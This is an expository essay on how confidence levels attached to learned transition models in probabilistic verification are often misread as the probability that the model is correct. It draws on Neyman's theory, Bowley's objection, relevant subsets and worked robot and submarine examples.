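# Misreading confidence statements about learned dynamics as probabilities that the model is correct

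## Learned transition models and the guarantees computed from them

Probabilistic verification uses a mathematical model of a system to calculate how likely the system is to do something it must never do, such as a robot hitting a wall or a software agent disclosing private data. The calculation needs the probability of each thing that can happen next. Nobody knows these probabilities for most real systems, so developers estimate them from logs of past runs. Because the logs are finite, the estimates have some error. The verifier (the program that does the calculation) allows for this error by using a set of candidate models instead of a single one. The result then comes with a statement such as "with confidence 95%, the true model lies in this set".

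A 95% confidence statement about learned dynamics does not imply a 95% probability that the model is correct, though it is easily misread that way. The difference affects how much safety a developer can claim.

### Markov decision processes

The usual model for this work is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) defines it by a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, an initial state, and a function P that gives the transition probability P(s, a, s′), which is the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities are assumed to depend only on the present state and action, not on how the system got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines what happens, so the probability of ever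 reaching a bad state is a definite number.

A delivery robot waiting at a doorway can cross it fast or slowly. Either way, it reaches the far side, gives up and returns to its depot, or hits the door frame. That makes four states (doorway, far side, depot, collision), two actions and six transition probabilities, three for each action. If the six probabilities were known, verification would require only arithmetic.

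A state can describe more than a place. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification for agents built on language models, a state covers the agent's task, memory and history of tool calls, with labels for facts such as whether the agent has exposed personal information. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor built on this idea, collects traces of an agent at work, translates each step into a combination of safety-relevant facts, and counts how often one combination follows another. The statistics are much the same as for the robot.

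### From counts to intervals

A log is a list of (state, action, next state) triples. Let n be the number of triples with state s and action a, and let k be the number of those with next state s′. The natural estimate of P(s, a, s′) is k/n. Estimating every transition probability this way gives a learned model.

Suppose the developer has logged 200 fast crossings, of which 184 ended on the far side, 14 at the depot and 2 in a collision. The estimated probabilities are 0.92, 0.07 and 0.01. Of 200 slow crossings, 158 ended on the far side, 42 at the depot and none in a collision, which gives 0.79, 0.21 and 0. The zero is unreliable, because a robot that collides in 1% of slow crossings would still complete 200 without a collision about 13% of the time (0.99^200).

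The verifier replaces each estimate with an interval. It treats the crossings as independent trials with the same unknown collision probability and applies a formula that computes an interval from k and n. The formula has a failure allowance, γ. Whatever the true probability is, the chance of drawing a log whose interval misses it is at most γ. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) presents the two common formulas side by side.

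The older habit is to use Hoeffding's inequality. It bounds the chance that k/n misses the true probability by η or more at 2·exp(−2nη²). Setting that bound equal to γ and solving gives

η = √( ln(2/γ) / (2n) ),

and the interval runs from k/n − η to k/n + η, cut off at 0 and 1. The width depends on n and γ alone. That is convenient but wasteful, because a rare event varies far less from sample to sample than the toss of a fair coin does, and Hoeffding's inequality makes the same allowance for both.

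The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of the count. Its upper end is the probability at which a count of k or fewer would have a chance of exactly γ/2, and its lower end is the probability at which a count of k or more would have that chance. In the form that software uses,

lower end = B⁻¹(γ/2; k, n − k + 1), upper end = B⁻¹(1 − γ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B⁻¹(q; a, b) is the q-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters a and b. When k is 0 the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to 1 − (γ/2)^(1/n).

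Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe Hoeffding's inequality as the standard choice in the verification literature up to then. They cut the number of samples needed by up to two orders of magnitude by using sharper intervals and making better use of what the verifier already knows about the model. Some intervals are narrower than Clopper–Pearson, such as the Wilson interval, which relies on a normal approximation. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) used a version of the Wilson interval with a continuity correction in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) argues that Wilson intervals can miss the true probability more often than their stated confidence level allows, especially when that probability is near 0 or 1. Collision probabilities should be near 0,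 so the wider Clopper–Pearson interval seems the right choice for a safety case.

A Clopper–Pearson interval cannot rule out a transition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the interval's upper end stays above zero however many trials pass without the transition occurring.

### Dividing δ and taking the worst case

The learned model of the doorway has six intervals, and it is correct only if each one contains the true probability of its transition. If each interval had a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 30%. Verifiers account for this with the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is never more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep the total failure allowance at δ over m transitions, the verifier builds each interval with γ = δ/m. The rule does not require the failures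 to be independent, which matters here because the three counts for fast crossings come from the same 200 crossings.

Papers differ slightly in what they count as a transition. In the basic construction of their 2026 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues divide δ by the number of all conceivable triples, which for the robot is 4 × 2 × 4 = 32. Lally and colleagues divide it only by the number of transitions that involve chance, which is 6 for the robot. With δ = 0.05 and six transitions, γ ≈ 0.0083 for each interval. The table shows the ranges for the collision probability before and after the division.

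| Log | Hoeffding, γ = 0.05 | Clopper–Pearson, γ = 0.05 | Hoeffding, γ = 0.05/6 | Clopper–Pearson, γ = 0.05/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: 2 collisions in 200 | 0 to 10.6% | 0.12% to 3.57% | 0 to 12.7% | 0.05% to 4.66% |
| Slow: 0 collisions in 200 | 0 to 9.6% | 0 to 1.83% | 0 to 11.7% | 0 to 2.70% |

The division widens the intervals only moderately, because their width depends on γ only through a logarithm. The largest benchmark in the 2026 paper by Schnitzer and colleagues, a Mars rover navigating via two unreliable satellite channels, has 9,591,771 transitions, and the paper uses a confidence level of 0.999. An even split would leave each interval an allowance of about one in ten billion, but Hoeffding intervals would be only about 1.8 times as wide as for a single transition.

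The result is an interval model, also called an interval MDP, which has the same states and actions as before and a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability. A candidate model is any set of transition probabilities that lie within these bounds and sum to 1 for each state and action. The confidence set contains all candidate models. The confidence procedure is the method that computes this set from a log, and 1 − δ is its confidence level.

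The verifier computes a single safety figure from infinitely many candidate models by taking the worst case. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) explains the method as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an imaginary opponent, called nature, chooses the transition probabilities within the set that do the most damage. At the doorway, nature sets the collision probability for a fast crossing to 4.66% and divides the rest between the other two outcomes. For a slow crossing, it sets the collision probability to 2.70%. The verifier therefore recommends crossing slowly and reports a collision probability of at most 2.70%, compared with a raw estimate of zero.

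On longer routes the same step repeats at every state. Let V(s) be the worst-case probability of a collision starting from s, with V = 1 at a collision and V = 0 at a safe end. Then

V(s) = min over actions a of max over allowed distributions μ of Σ μ(s′)·V(s′),

and the verifier applies this equation over and over until the values settle. The method handles large models. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, ran a worst-case analysis of this type on drone models with up to 14.9 million transitions.

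Worst-case answers can be too cautious to be useful. The calculation allows each transition to take its worst value separately, even where a single cause, such as the reliability of one radio channel, governs thousands of them. For the largest rover model, ordinary intervals learned from 100,000 logged trajectories placed the mission's success probability between 0 and 0.877. When Schnitzer and colleagues also used the known links between transitions, the range narrowed to 0.599–0.635 with the same data and confidence level.

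The worst-case step is purely deductive. If the true transition probabilities lie in the confidence set, the true collision probability cannot exceed the highest collision probability over that set. The only statistical doubt is whether the set contains the true transition probabilities, and δ is the only figure in the report that concerns this.

### A thousand clean runs

In a smaller example, a developer has the robot perform one manoeuvre 1,000 times and logs the outcomes. Before starting, the developer decides to certify that the collision probability is below 0.003 if no run ends in a collision, and to certify nothing otherwise. No run ends in a collision, so the developer issues the certificate.

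The rule has a confidence level of 95%. If the true collision probability is exactly 0.003, the chance of a clean log is 0.997^1000, or 4.96%, and if the true probability is higher, the chance is smaller. If the true probability is lower than 0.003, any certificate the developer issues is true. The rule therefore leads to a false certificate at most 4.96% of the time, whatever the true collision probability is.

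This is again the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, with the whole 5% assigned to the upper end because it is not a problem if the robot is safer than the interval allows. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) = 0.00299. The rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n when there are no events in n trials, rounds this up to 0.003. The bound covers only one transition, so δ does not need to be divided. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the same log with all 5% on the upper side, would give 0.0387, about thirteen times as much.

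The sample size has to be fixed at 1,000 runs in advance, as it is here. A developer who instead kept driving until 1,000 clean runs had come in a row would eventually get the certificate for any robot that does not collide on every run. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) found a subtler form of this mistake in most earlier methods that alternate between sampling and checking and stop once the interval looks narrow enough. These methods use the full allowance δ again at every check, which invalidates their proofs.

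Now the robot has a mission of ten such manoeuvres. The interval model allows a collision probability from 0 to 0.003 for each manoeuvre, so the worst case is 0.003 every time. The chance of at least one collision is then 1 − 0.997^10, or 2.96%. The verifier reports, with 95% confidence, that the mission's collision probability is at most ε = 2.96%. (Papers on model checking often use ε for the precision of an estimate; here it is the bound on the chance of failure in operation.) With the Hoeffding bound of 0.0387 per manoeuvre, the mission's bound would be about 33%.

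That report contains two numbers, ε = 2.96% and δ = 5%, and both look like probabilities of something going wrong. ε is easy to interpret. If the robot's true collision probability per manoeuvre is 0.003, about 3 in 100 missions will include a collision over a long series, and fewer will if the true probability is lower.

The notation of Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, keeps the second number visibly apart from the first. Their method is among the newest versions of the construction. It covers systems with continuous positions and speeds by cutting the range of possible states into cells, and it uses known limits on how sharply the dynamics change within a cell to find bounds that hold at every point of it. Their guarantee reads, with the symbols slightly simplified,

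Q^N( P_model(φ) ≤ P_system(φ) ) ≥ 1 − β.

Here φ is the safety requirement, P_model(φ) is the worst-case probability that the interval model meets it, P_system(φ) is the probability that the real system does, and β has the same role as δ. The formula nests the two P's, which are probabilities about the system in operation, inside Q^N, which is a probability about the drawing of the N logged samples.

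The 95% is a probability over the random draw of test runs, and that draw is finished by the time anyone reads the developer's certificate. The log shows 1,000 runs without a collision, the confidence set runs from 0 to 0.003, and the robot's collision probability is a fixed, unknown number, so the 95% is not the probability that this particular set contains it.

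## What the 1−δ measures

The confidence level is the success rate of a method over all the logs that the method might have had to work with. Let C(D) be the confidence set that a procedure C returns for a log D. The procedure has confidence level 1 − δ if, for every model P∗ that could be the true one,

Pr( P∗ ∈ C(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ, where D is a log from a system with transition probabilities P∗.

Coverage is the name for the event inside the brackets, and also for its probability.

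Only the log is random in this formula. Logging again would give different counts and therefore a different set, but P∗ would stay the same. "The true model lies in the set" and "the set contains the true model" describe the same event, but the second wording is safer because its subject is the set, which is what varies.

The condition "for every model P∗" means that the procedure must achieve the 95% success rate for each possible robot separately. A procedure that worked for safe robots and failed for dangerous ones would be useless to a developer who does not know which kind is on the test track. Because the rate holds for each robot, the guarantee requires no assumption about how common dangerous robots are.

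### Repeating the thousand runs

The developer with 1,000 clean runs had a rule only for clean logs, but a full confidence procedure needs a set for every possible log. With the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, the set for the collision probability runs from 0 to 0.299% after a clean log, 0 to 0.47% after one collision, 0 to 0.63% after two, and so on.

Suppose the true collision probability is 0.5%, and 1,000 teams each log 1,000 runs of identical robots. About 7 teams would see no collisions and about 33 would see exactly one. The confidence sets from those 40 teams would lie entirely below 0.5%, so they would exclude the true value. The other 960 sets would contain it, making the coverage 96%. The ε for a mission of ten manoeuvres would also vary between teams, from about 3% after no collisions to 4.6% after one and 6.1% after two, although the true probability of a collision during the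 mission is 4.9% for every team.

The binomial distribution gives the same calculation for other robots.

| True collision probability | Logs with no collision | Logs whose set misses the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 0% |
| 0.3% | 4.96% | 4.96% |
| 0.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.0% |
| 1% | 0.004% | 2.9% |

The share of misses moves up and down because collisions come in whole numbers, but it never exceeds 5%. It is zero for a robot that collides in 0.1% of runs, since even the shortest possible set reaches 0.299%. The developer does not know which row applies, so the only coverage they can safely state in advance is the lowest over all possible rows, which is 95%.

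### Neyman's three steps

This way of thinking comes from the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman. Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation Based on the Classical Theory of Probability*, gave the practical statistician three steps to follow:

1. Perform the random experiment and record the data.
2. Calculate a lower and an upper limit from the data, using formulas chosen beforehand.
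3. State that the true value lies between the limits.

The third step is an assertion with no percentage attached. Neyman uses the percentage to justify the routine. The three steps together form a random experiment that ends in a correct statement with a known probability, say 0.99. By the law of large numbers, someone who always follows the steps will be right in about 99% of cases.

The cases in the long run can differ. Neyman imagined a statistician who works on a thousand different estimation problems, each with its own unknown quantity and probability law. For a verification team, the long run would be every model it ever learns, whether of a robot, a drone or a software agent, so the 99% is meaningful even if the team logs each robot only once.

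He added in a footnote that the data must follow the probability law the formulas assume. For logged runs, this means the trials must be independent and the transition probabilities must stay constant. If the robot's wheels wear down during the 1,000 runs, there is no single collision probability for the interval to cover, and the 95% figure is no longer justified.

Neyman then asked whether, once a sample has been drawn and the limits have come out as, say, 1 and 2, the probability that the true value lies between them equals the stated level. His answer was "obviously in the negative". The true value is an unknown constant, and in his theory the probability that a constant lies between 1 and 2 is either one or zero. He compared such constants to the 1,000th decimal of π, which was unknown to him but did not depend on any random experiment. The robot's collision probability is also a constant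 of this kind.

The denial depends on Neyman's theory of probability. He knew that his contemporary Harold Jeffreys had a different theory, in which prior knowledge can justify a fractional probability for an unknown constant, and he considered both legitimate. A probability that the obtained set contains the constant can therefore be meaningful. But it is a different quantity from the confidence level and needs different inputs, so Neyman's calculation does not supply it.

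### Before and after the data

Two expressions make the difference exact. The probability before the data is

Pr( P∗ ∈ C(D) | P∗ ),

in which the true model is held fixed and the log varies. The probability after the data is

Pr( P∗ ∈ C(d) | D = d ),

in which d is the log actually obtained, so the set no longer varies. Neyman wrote down a version of each. He dropped the second because, for a constant P∗, it can only be zero or one, and he built his theory on the first.

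In a later book of lectures, *Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952), Neyman explained that the second expression can be a frequency other than zero or one only if the true value also varies. We could then repeat the experiment millions of times, drawing a new true value each time from a known distribution, and keep only the repetitions that gave the same data as the real experiment. The after-data probability is the share of these in which the true value lies in the interval. For a confidence interval, that share depends on the distribution of true values and generally differs from 95%.

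For robots, this means looking only at those with clean logs, each of which gives the set 0 to 0.299%. That set always contains the true collision probability if the factory makes only robots with a probability of 0.1%, and never does if it makes only robots with a probability of 0.5%. Before any data are collected, coverage is at least 95% in both factories.

In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2016) distinguish a confidence procedure, which is a random process, from a confidence interval, which is one fixed result of that process. They call it the "fundamental confidence fallacy" to infer the plausibility of a particular interval from the procedure's success rate.

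They also quote a 1941 passage in which Neyman described what a user of the method does with the interval. The user decides to behave as if the true value lies in it, without concluding or believing that it does. In Neyman's view, the reasoning ended once somebody had derived the procedure, and the user then applies a policy. A developer who thinks this way would have no opinion about this particular robot, but would release it after a clean log because releasing robots on such terms rarely goes wrong.

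### Bowley's objection

Neyman first presented confidence intervals in English in June 1934, in a paper on survey sampling that he read to the Royal Statistical Society, and the first objection came that day. The printed version, Neyman (1934), *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, includes the discussion that followed. Arthur Bowley, an economist who had pioneered sample surveys in Britain, proposed the vote of thanks and used it to attack the theory, saying he was "not at all sure that the 'confidence' is not a 'confidence trick'".

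Bowley considered a sample of 1,000 in which one item in ten has some quality, with limits of roughly 80 and 120 per thousand. He argued that an investigator needs to know the chance that the proportion in the whole population lies within those limits. With this method, the investigator knows only that either the proportion is within the limits or something improbable has happened. To weigh these two possibilities, the investigator must judge how likely various proportions were to begin with, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

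Neyman conceded that the chance Bowley wanted depends on the prior, as "simple algebra" shows, and that no new method could change that. He had therefore replaced the investigator's question with one that can be answered whatever the prior is: how often will someone who always applies a certain rule be wrong? He wrote that the confidence level belongs to the system of intervals as a whole, not to separate intervals.

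He illustrated this with three draws, with replacement, from a bag of black and other balls. He agreed that if all three are black, one can say little more than Bowley had, that either the share of black balls is rather large or something improbable has happened. But the method starts before the draw, by preparing a statement for each of the four possible counts of black balls. At 95%, the Clopper–Pearson formula gives these statements:

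| Black balls drawn | Statement about the share of black balls in the bag |
|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.71 |
| 1 | between 0.01 and 0.91 |
| 2 | between 0.09 and 0.99 |
| 3 | above 0.29 |

Whatever the bag contains, following the four lines on the list produces a false statement at most 5% of the time. The 5% applies to the four lines together, not to the last line by itself.

Bowley still objected in the 1937 edition of his textbook, which Aldrich (2008), in *Professor A. L. Bowley's Theory of the Representative Method*, identifies as his last word on the matter. Bowley wrote there that an investigator with only one sample has to base any action on that sample, and gave the example of a survey of living conditions in London that might decide whether children received milk. According to Brewer, in *The Second Controversy*, an account of the dispute published by Statistics Canada, statisticians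 seem to have accepted Neyman's argument for confidence intervals mainly because he was right about two other matters in the same paper.

Neyman and Bowley agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about which question a statistician should answer. Neyman's example of a user was a seed-testing station, which tests one batch after another and can tolerate a known error rate. Someone who has to work beside a particular robot is in Bowley's position, as is a developer with one log and one release decision to make. For them, Neyman's figure describes the testing method, and it bears on their question only when combined with something else, such as a prior.

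### How verification papers word the guarantee

Verification theorems inherit Neyman's guarantee, but their authors do not always make clear what is random. One of the clearest statements is in Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, which computes controllers for systems such as a drone in gusty wind. The method draws N samples of the random disturbance, counts how many would carry the drone from one region of space to another, and turns the counts into an interval for each transition probability. The guarantee for one interval is

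ℙ^N( p_low ≤ P(s, a, s′) ≤ p_high ) ≥ 1 − 2β,

where β is the failure allowance for each end. As in the formula of Nazeri and colleagues, the exponent N marks a probability over the drawing of the samples. Both ends of the interval depend on the samples, and the transition probability in the middle does not.

Badings and colleagues treat the drone's mass differently. They assume only that it lies in a known range, 0.75 to 1.25 kg in their example, and require the controller to work for every value in it. They consider a probability distribution over the masses unrealistic because they have no information about which are likely, so the confidence level doesn't depend on how likely each mass is.

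The exponent disappears in the paper's main theorem, which concerns the whole flight. Let V be the probability that the drone reaches its goal safely and V_low the worst-case value computed from the interval model. With L regions and M actions, the theorem reads

ℙ( V ≥ V_low ) ≥ 1 − 2βLM.

The outer ℙ is over the draw of the N samples, because V and V_low are both fixed numbers once the controller has been computed and vary only if the samples are drawn again. The missing exponent therefore belongs on the outer ℙ. Without it, a reader could easily take the outer ℙ to be over the gusts during the flight, since V is itself a probability over those gusts and the paper writes it with the same plain ℙ.

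*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) states that the true MDP lies within the learned uncertain MDP with probability at least 1 − γ, where γ is the total failure allowance. This statement doesn't mention the log, and its subject is the true MDP, which the paper elsewhere describes as "unknown but fixed". Someone who already has a learned model will naturally read the statement as a probability about where the true MDP lies.

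Suilen and colleagues guarantee coverage, meaning that whatever the true MDP is, the probability of drawing a log whose learned model contains it is at least 1 − γ. Their proof applies Hoeffding's inequality directly and uses no prior, so 1 − γ cannot be a posterior probability that the learned model contains the true MDP. The result is easier to misread as one because it appears in a section on Bayesian learning, next to a second method that does start from prior intervals.

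The proposition is a standard result, but it does not follow from the formula printed just before it. That formula divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound requires dividing γ by that number. For the doorway robot, with 200 crossings per action, six transitions and γ = 0.05, the printed formula gives a half-width of 1.6 percentage points, while the correct half-width is 11.7 points. With this correction, the guarantee from Suilen and colleagues is as sound as the one from Badings and colleagues.

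Both papers describe their guarantees as "PAC", short for "probably approximately correct". "Probably" refers to the draw of the data and "approximately" to the width of the interval, but neither meaning is clear from the term alone.

### Probabilities over logs, runs or both

A developer who calls a robot "safe with high probability" may be thinking of ε, which bounds a probability over runs of one fixed robot. That probability doesn't depend on whether anyone has tested the robot.

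Coverage is a probability over logs. Under the certificate, with probability at least 1 − δ over logs, the ε computed from the log is at least the true collision probability, which is taken over runs.

Conformal prediction, a popular way of attaching error rates to the outputs of machine-learning models, offers a guarantee over both at once. It uses past cases to predict a range for the next one. The developer chooses a score for each run, such as the robot's largest deviation from its planned path. Given n past scores and a tolerated error rate a, the developer sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the kth score as the limit, where k is (n + 1)(1 − a) rounded up. The prediction is that the next run's score will not exceed this limit.

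The proof needs only one assumption, that the n + 1 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. The next score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1, leaving ties aside, so it is among the k smallest with probability k/(n + 1). Hence

Pr_log and next run( next score ≤ limit ) ≥ 1 − a.

Statisticians call this a marginal guarantee, because it averages over the possible logs as well as over the next run.

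Suppose the developer sets the limit at the largest deviation seen in 1,000 runs. The chance that the next run exceeds it, averaged over possible logs, is 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. In some logs the largest deviation happens to be small, so future runs will exceed the limit more often. If scores vary continuously, about 37% of logs give a limit that future runs exceed more than 0.1% of the time.

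The same log also supports a coverage-type statement. The limit falls below the deviation that exactly 0.3% of runs exceed only if all 1,000 logged runs do, and the chance of that is 4.96%, as for the clean log. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of future runs will exceed the limit. This is consistent with claiming a marginal error rate of 0.1%, which is also correct.

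The choice matters once the robot is in service, because every later run uses the limit from the same log. Based on the marginal figure, about 10 of 10,000 runs would be expected to exceed the limit, but for about one log in twenty the expected number is above 30.

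## Why the confidence level does not carry over to the set obtained

A developer can accept that the 95% belongs to the procedure and still want to apply it to the set on the desk. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The procedure returns a set that contains the true model for 95% of logs.
2. The set obtained is one that the procedure returned.
3. Nothing anyone knows marks this log out as better or worse than the others.
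4. Therefore the probability that this set contains the true model is 95%.

*Coherent frequentism* (2009), a paper on when a confidence level can serve as betting odds, describes carrying the level over to the set obtained as direct inference, a step from the share of a population that has some property to a degree of certainty about one member. It adds that many people who know the definition of a confidence interval are still much surer of an observed 99% interval than of a 50% interval from the same data. This is reasonable, since the 99% interval normally contains the 50% one, but it only ranks the two intervals and doesn't give the probability the developer wants.

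The first two steps are sound as long as the procedure's assumptions hold. The third is a claim about what someone can learn from a log, and it can fail completely. Morey and colleagues give a deliberately silly example, a procedure that takes two independent measurements of some quantity and returns the set of all numbers if the first is larger than the second, and the empty set otherwise. The returned set contains the true mean for half of all data sets, so this is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet its user always knows whether the set contains the mean.

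### The lost submarine

The same thing happens with procedures that people might really use. Morey and colleagues compare several 50% confidence intervals for the position of a submersible's rescue hatch, using a problem that has a version from the 1930s. The submersible is 10 metres long and has lost contact with its support ship. The hatch is exactly halfway along it, and the ship's crew has one attempt at dropping a line onto the hatch. Two bubbles have come up, each from an independent random point along the craft's length, so neither can be more than 5 metres from the hatch.

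Three of the intervals have the midpoint between the bubbles as their centre:

- The fixed interval reaches 1.46 metres to either side, because the midpoint falls within that distance of the hatch for half of all pairs of bubbles.
- The bubble-to-bubble interval runs from one bubble to the other. It misses only if both bubbles come from the same side of the hatch, which has a probability of one half.
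- The middle-half interval takes the positions that are still possible for the hatch and keeps the central half of them.

Let d be the gap between the bubbles. Since both are within 5 metres of the hatch, the hatch must be within 5 − d/2 metres of their midpoint. Over many pairs with the same gap, the hatch's position relative to the midpoint is spread evenly across that range. An interval of half-width h around the midpoint therefore contains the hatch in a fraction h/(5 − d/2) of those pairs, or in all of them if h is larger than 5 − d/2.

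When the bubbles are half a metre apart, the hatch can be up to 4.75 metres from their midpoint. The fixed interval then contains the hatch in 1.46/4.75, or 31%, of cases, and the bubble-to-bubble interval in 0.25/4.75, or 5%. When the bubbles are 9 metres apart, they must have come from near the two ends of the craft, so the hatch is within half a metre of the midpoint.

| 50% interval | All pairs of bubbles | Bubbles 0.5 m apart | Bubbles 9 m apart |
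|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 50% | 31% | 100% |
| Bubble-to-bubble | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| Middle-half | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The crew can see how far apart the bubbles are. If they come up at the 1-metre and 1.5-metre marks, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6. The bubble-to-bubble interval covers only half a metre of that 9.5-metre range, so 50% is too high an estimate of the chance that it contains the hatch. If the bubbles are 9 metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch, and 50% is too low. A quarter of all pairs are more than 5 metres apart, and for these the interval always contains the hatch. It contains the hatch for only a third of the remaining pairs.

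By the standards of confidence theory, the bubble-to-bubble rule needs only a small change to become the best of the three. When the gap is more than 5 metres, the interval includes impossible positions, and removing them doesn't change how often it contains the true position. The trimmed rule excludes every wrong position more often than the other rules do, which is the criterion Neyman used to rank procedures. The middle-half interval, the only one whose success rate is the same for every gap, does worse by this criterion.

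The trimmed rule also returns the interval from 1 to 1.5 for two very different pairs of bubbles. When the bubbles are at 1 and 1.5, the rule succeeds 5% of the time. When they are at −3.5 and 6, the hatch must be between 1 and 1.5. Someone given only the interval and the 50% figure could not tell which pair had been observed.

### Nested intervals

For bubbles at 1 and 1.5, the three intervals are nested. The bubble-to-bubble interval runs from 1 to 1.5, the fixed one from about −0.2 to 2.7, and the middle-half one from about −1.1 to 3.6. If each had a 50% probability of containing the hatch, the parts of the two wider intervals outside the narrowest one would have zero probability. The hatch could not be at 2 or 3, although nothing the crew has seen counts against those positions.

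On this reading, the shortest of the three intervals also always has a 50% probability of being right, so a crew that always used the shortest should succeed half the time. It would actually succeed about 33% of the time, because the shortest interval is often short for bad reasons. In the 1934 discussion of Neyman's paper, R. A. Fisher warned that the theory gave up uniqueness and so risked contradictory inferences. The contradictions appear only if someone turns the levels into probabilities about the hatch, since all three 50% levels are true together as long as each describes its own rule.

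### Relevant subsets

The possible observations fall into groups with different success rates, depending on the gap between the bubbles. The statistician Casella traces the concern with such groups to Fisher, who asked which population, or "reference set", a statement of probability refers to. Buehler studied these groups mathematically in *Some Validity Criteria for Statistical Inferences* (1959), and statisticians now call them relevant subsets.

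For learned models the definition runs as follows. Let R be a group of logs that anyone can recognise from the log alone. R is a relevant subset for a procedure with level 1 − δ if there is some margin c > 0 such that either

Pr( P∗ ∈ C(D) | D ∈ R, P∗ ) ≤ 1 − δ − c for every possible true model P∗,

or the probability is at least 1 − δ + c for every P∗. The words "for every" do most of the work. A reader who doesn't know the true model can still be sure that the stated level is too high, or too low, for logs of this kind. In the submarine problem, pairs of bubbles less than 5 metres apart form a relevant subset for the bubble-to-bubble interval, since the success rate is one third wherever the hatch is.

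Student's t interval, the usual interval for a mean, also has relevant subsets. In *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) work through a sample of ten people with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.21, which gives a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Suppose we then learn from a reliable source that the population standard deviation is 0.15. The sample standard deviation is 1.4 times that value, so the interval is wider than it needed to be. Of all t intervals from samples with this ratio, 99.8% contain the true mean. The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 therefore belongs both to the full set of t intervals, 95% of which contain the true mean, and to a subset in which 99.8% do.

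The confidence level can fail to carry over even without the extra information. For any cut-off on the sample's standard deviation, 95% t intervals contain the true mean more than 95% of the time in samples above the cut-off and less often in samples below it. The effect is much smaller than in the submarine problem, which may be why few users of the t interval have heard of it.

### Unvisited actions and impossible sets

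Two features of learned transition models lead to confidence sets that are certain either to contain the true dynamics or to exclude them, and the developer can tell which.

First, a log may contain no example of some action in some state. In their 2024 paper, Schnitzer and colleagues give every transition that could follow such an action the interval [μ, 1], where μ is an arbitrarily small positive number. The interval excludes only the case where the transition is impossible, so it contains the true probability whatever the confidence level.

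If the developer of the doorway robot had logged 200 fast crossings and no slow ones, three of the six intervals would be certain to contain the true value. Each of the other three could miss it with a probability of at most 0.05/6, so the learned model would contain the truth at least 97.5% of the time, although the reported level would still be 95%. With no log at all, the learned model would contain every model with the right structure. A developer could correctly label that set 50%, 95% or 99.9%, because the formula returns the same set for all three levels, but its probability of containing the truth is 1 whichever label is used.

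Schnitzer and colleagues remark that the confidence in a learned model doesn't depend on the number or length of the logged runs. More data narrows the intervals but doesn't change the confidence level, so a level of 95% isn't evidence that the system has been tested much. Untested actions don't weaken the safety claim, because their worst case is a near-certain collision and the verifier will avoid them if it can. But they mean that every possible error is in the part of the model that the developer has data on, while the 95% refers to the whole model.

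The opposite case needs a little background knowledge. Suppose a robot is built symmetrically and drives on a uniform floor, so that its wheels must slip equally often on left turns and on right turns. The developer logs 200 turns each way and records no slips on the left and 12 on the right. An overall level of 95% allows each interval a 2.5% chance of failure. The Clopper–Pearson formula then gives

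left: 0 to 2.2%, right: 2.8% to 10.9%.

The two intervals do not overlap. A candidate model takes one slip probability from each, so no candidate gives the two turns the same slip probability. The true model does, so the confidence set certainly does not contain it.

Disjoint intervals don't conflict with the procedure's guarantee. If the symmetry is real, well under 1% of logs lead to them, and those logs are among the failures that the 5% allows for. But a developer who has such a log knows that it is one of the failures. If the levels were probabilities, the slip probability would have at least a 97.5% chance of being below 2.2% and at least a 97.5% chance of being above 2.8%, which is impossible because the two chances add up to more than 100%. Verification theorems guarantee "at least" the stated level, and two nested sets could both have at least that probability, but two disjoint sets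 can't at these levels.

A verifier that does not take the symmetry into account would select left turns and report a slip probability of at most 2.2% for each. If the true figure is 3% in both directions, that report is false. The remedy in Schnitzer and colleagues' paper is to pool the counts of transitions that are known to have the same probability. Twelve slips in 400 turns give a single 95% interval from 1.6% to 5.2%, which includes the gap between the two original intervals. A developer with this log should also check whether one tyre is worn, because a difference this large between left and right turns is evidence against the symmetry.

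Intervals that barely overlap are more dangerous than disjoint ones because the problem is harder to notice. If there were 10 slips on the right instead of 12, the two intervals would just overlap. Suppose the developer then uses the symmetry by keeping only the values that lie in both. This procedure is legitimate and has a level of at least 95%, but for this log it returns an interval around 2.17% that is about 0.002 percentage points wide. The slip probability seems to be known almost exactly, although the two halves of the log barely agree. Pooling them gives 1.2% to 4.5%. As with the bubbles half a metre apart, the interval is narrow because the data fit together badly, and its 95% level is a very poor guide to this particular log.

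### The interval as a claim drawn at random

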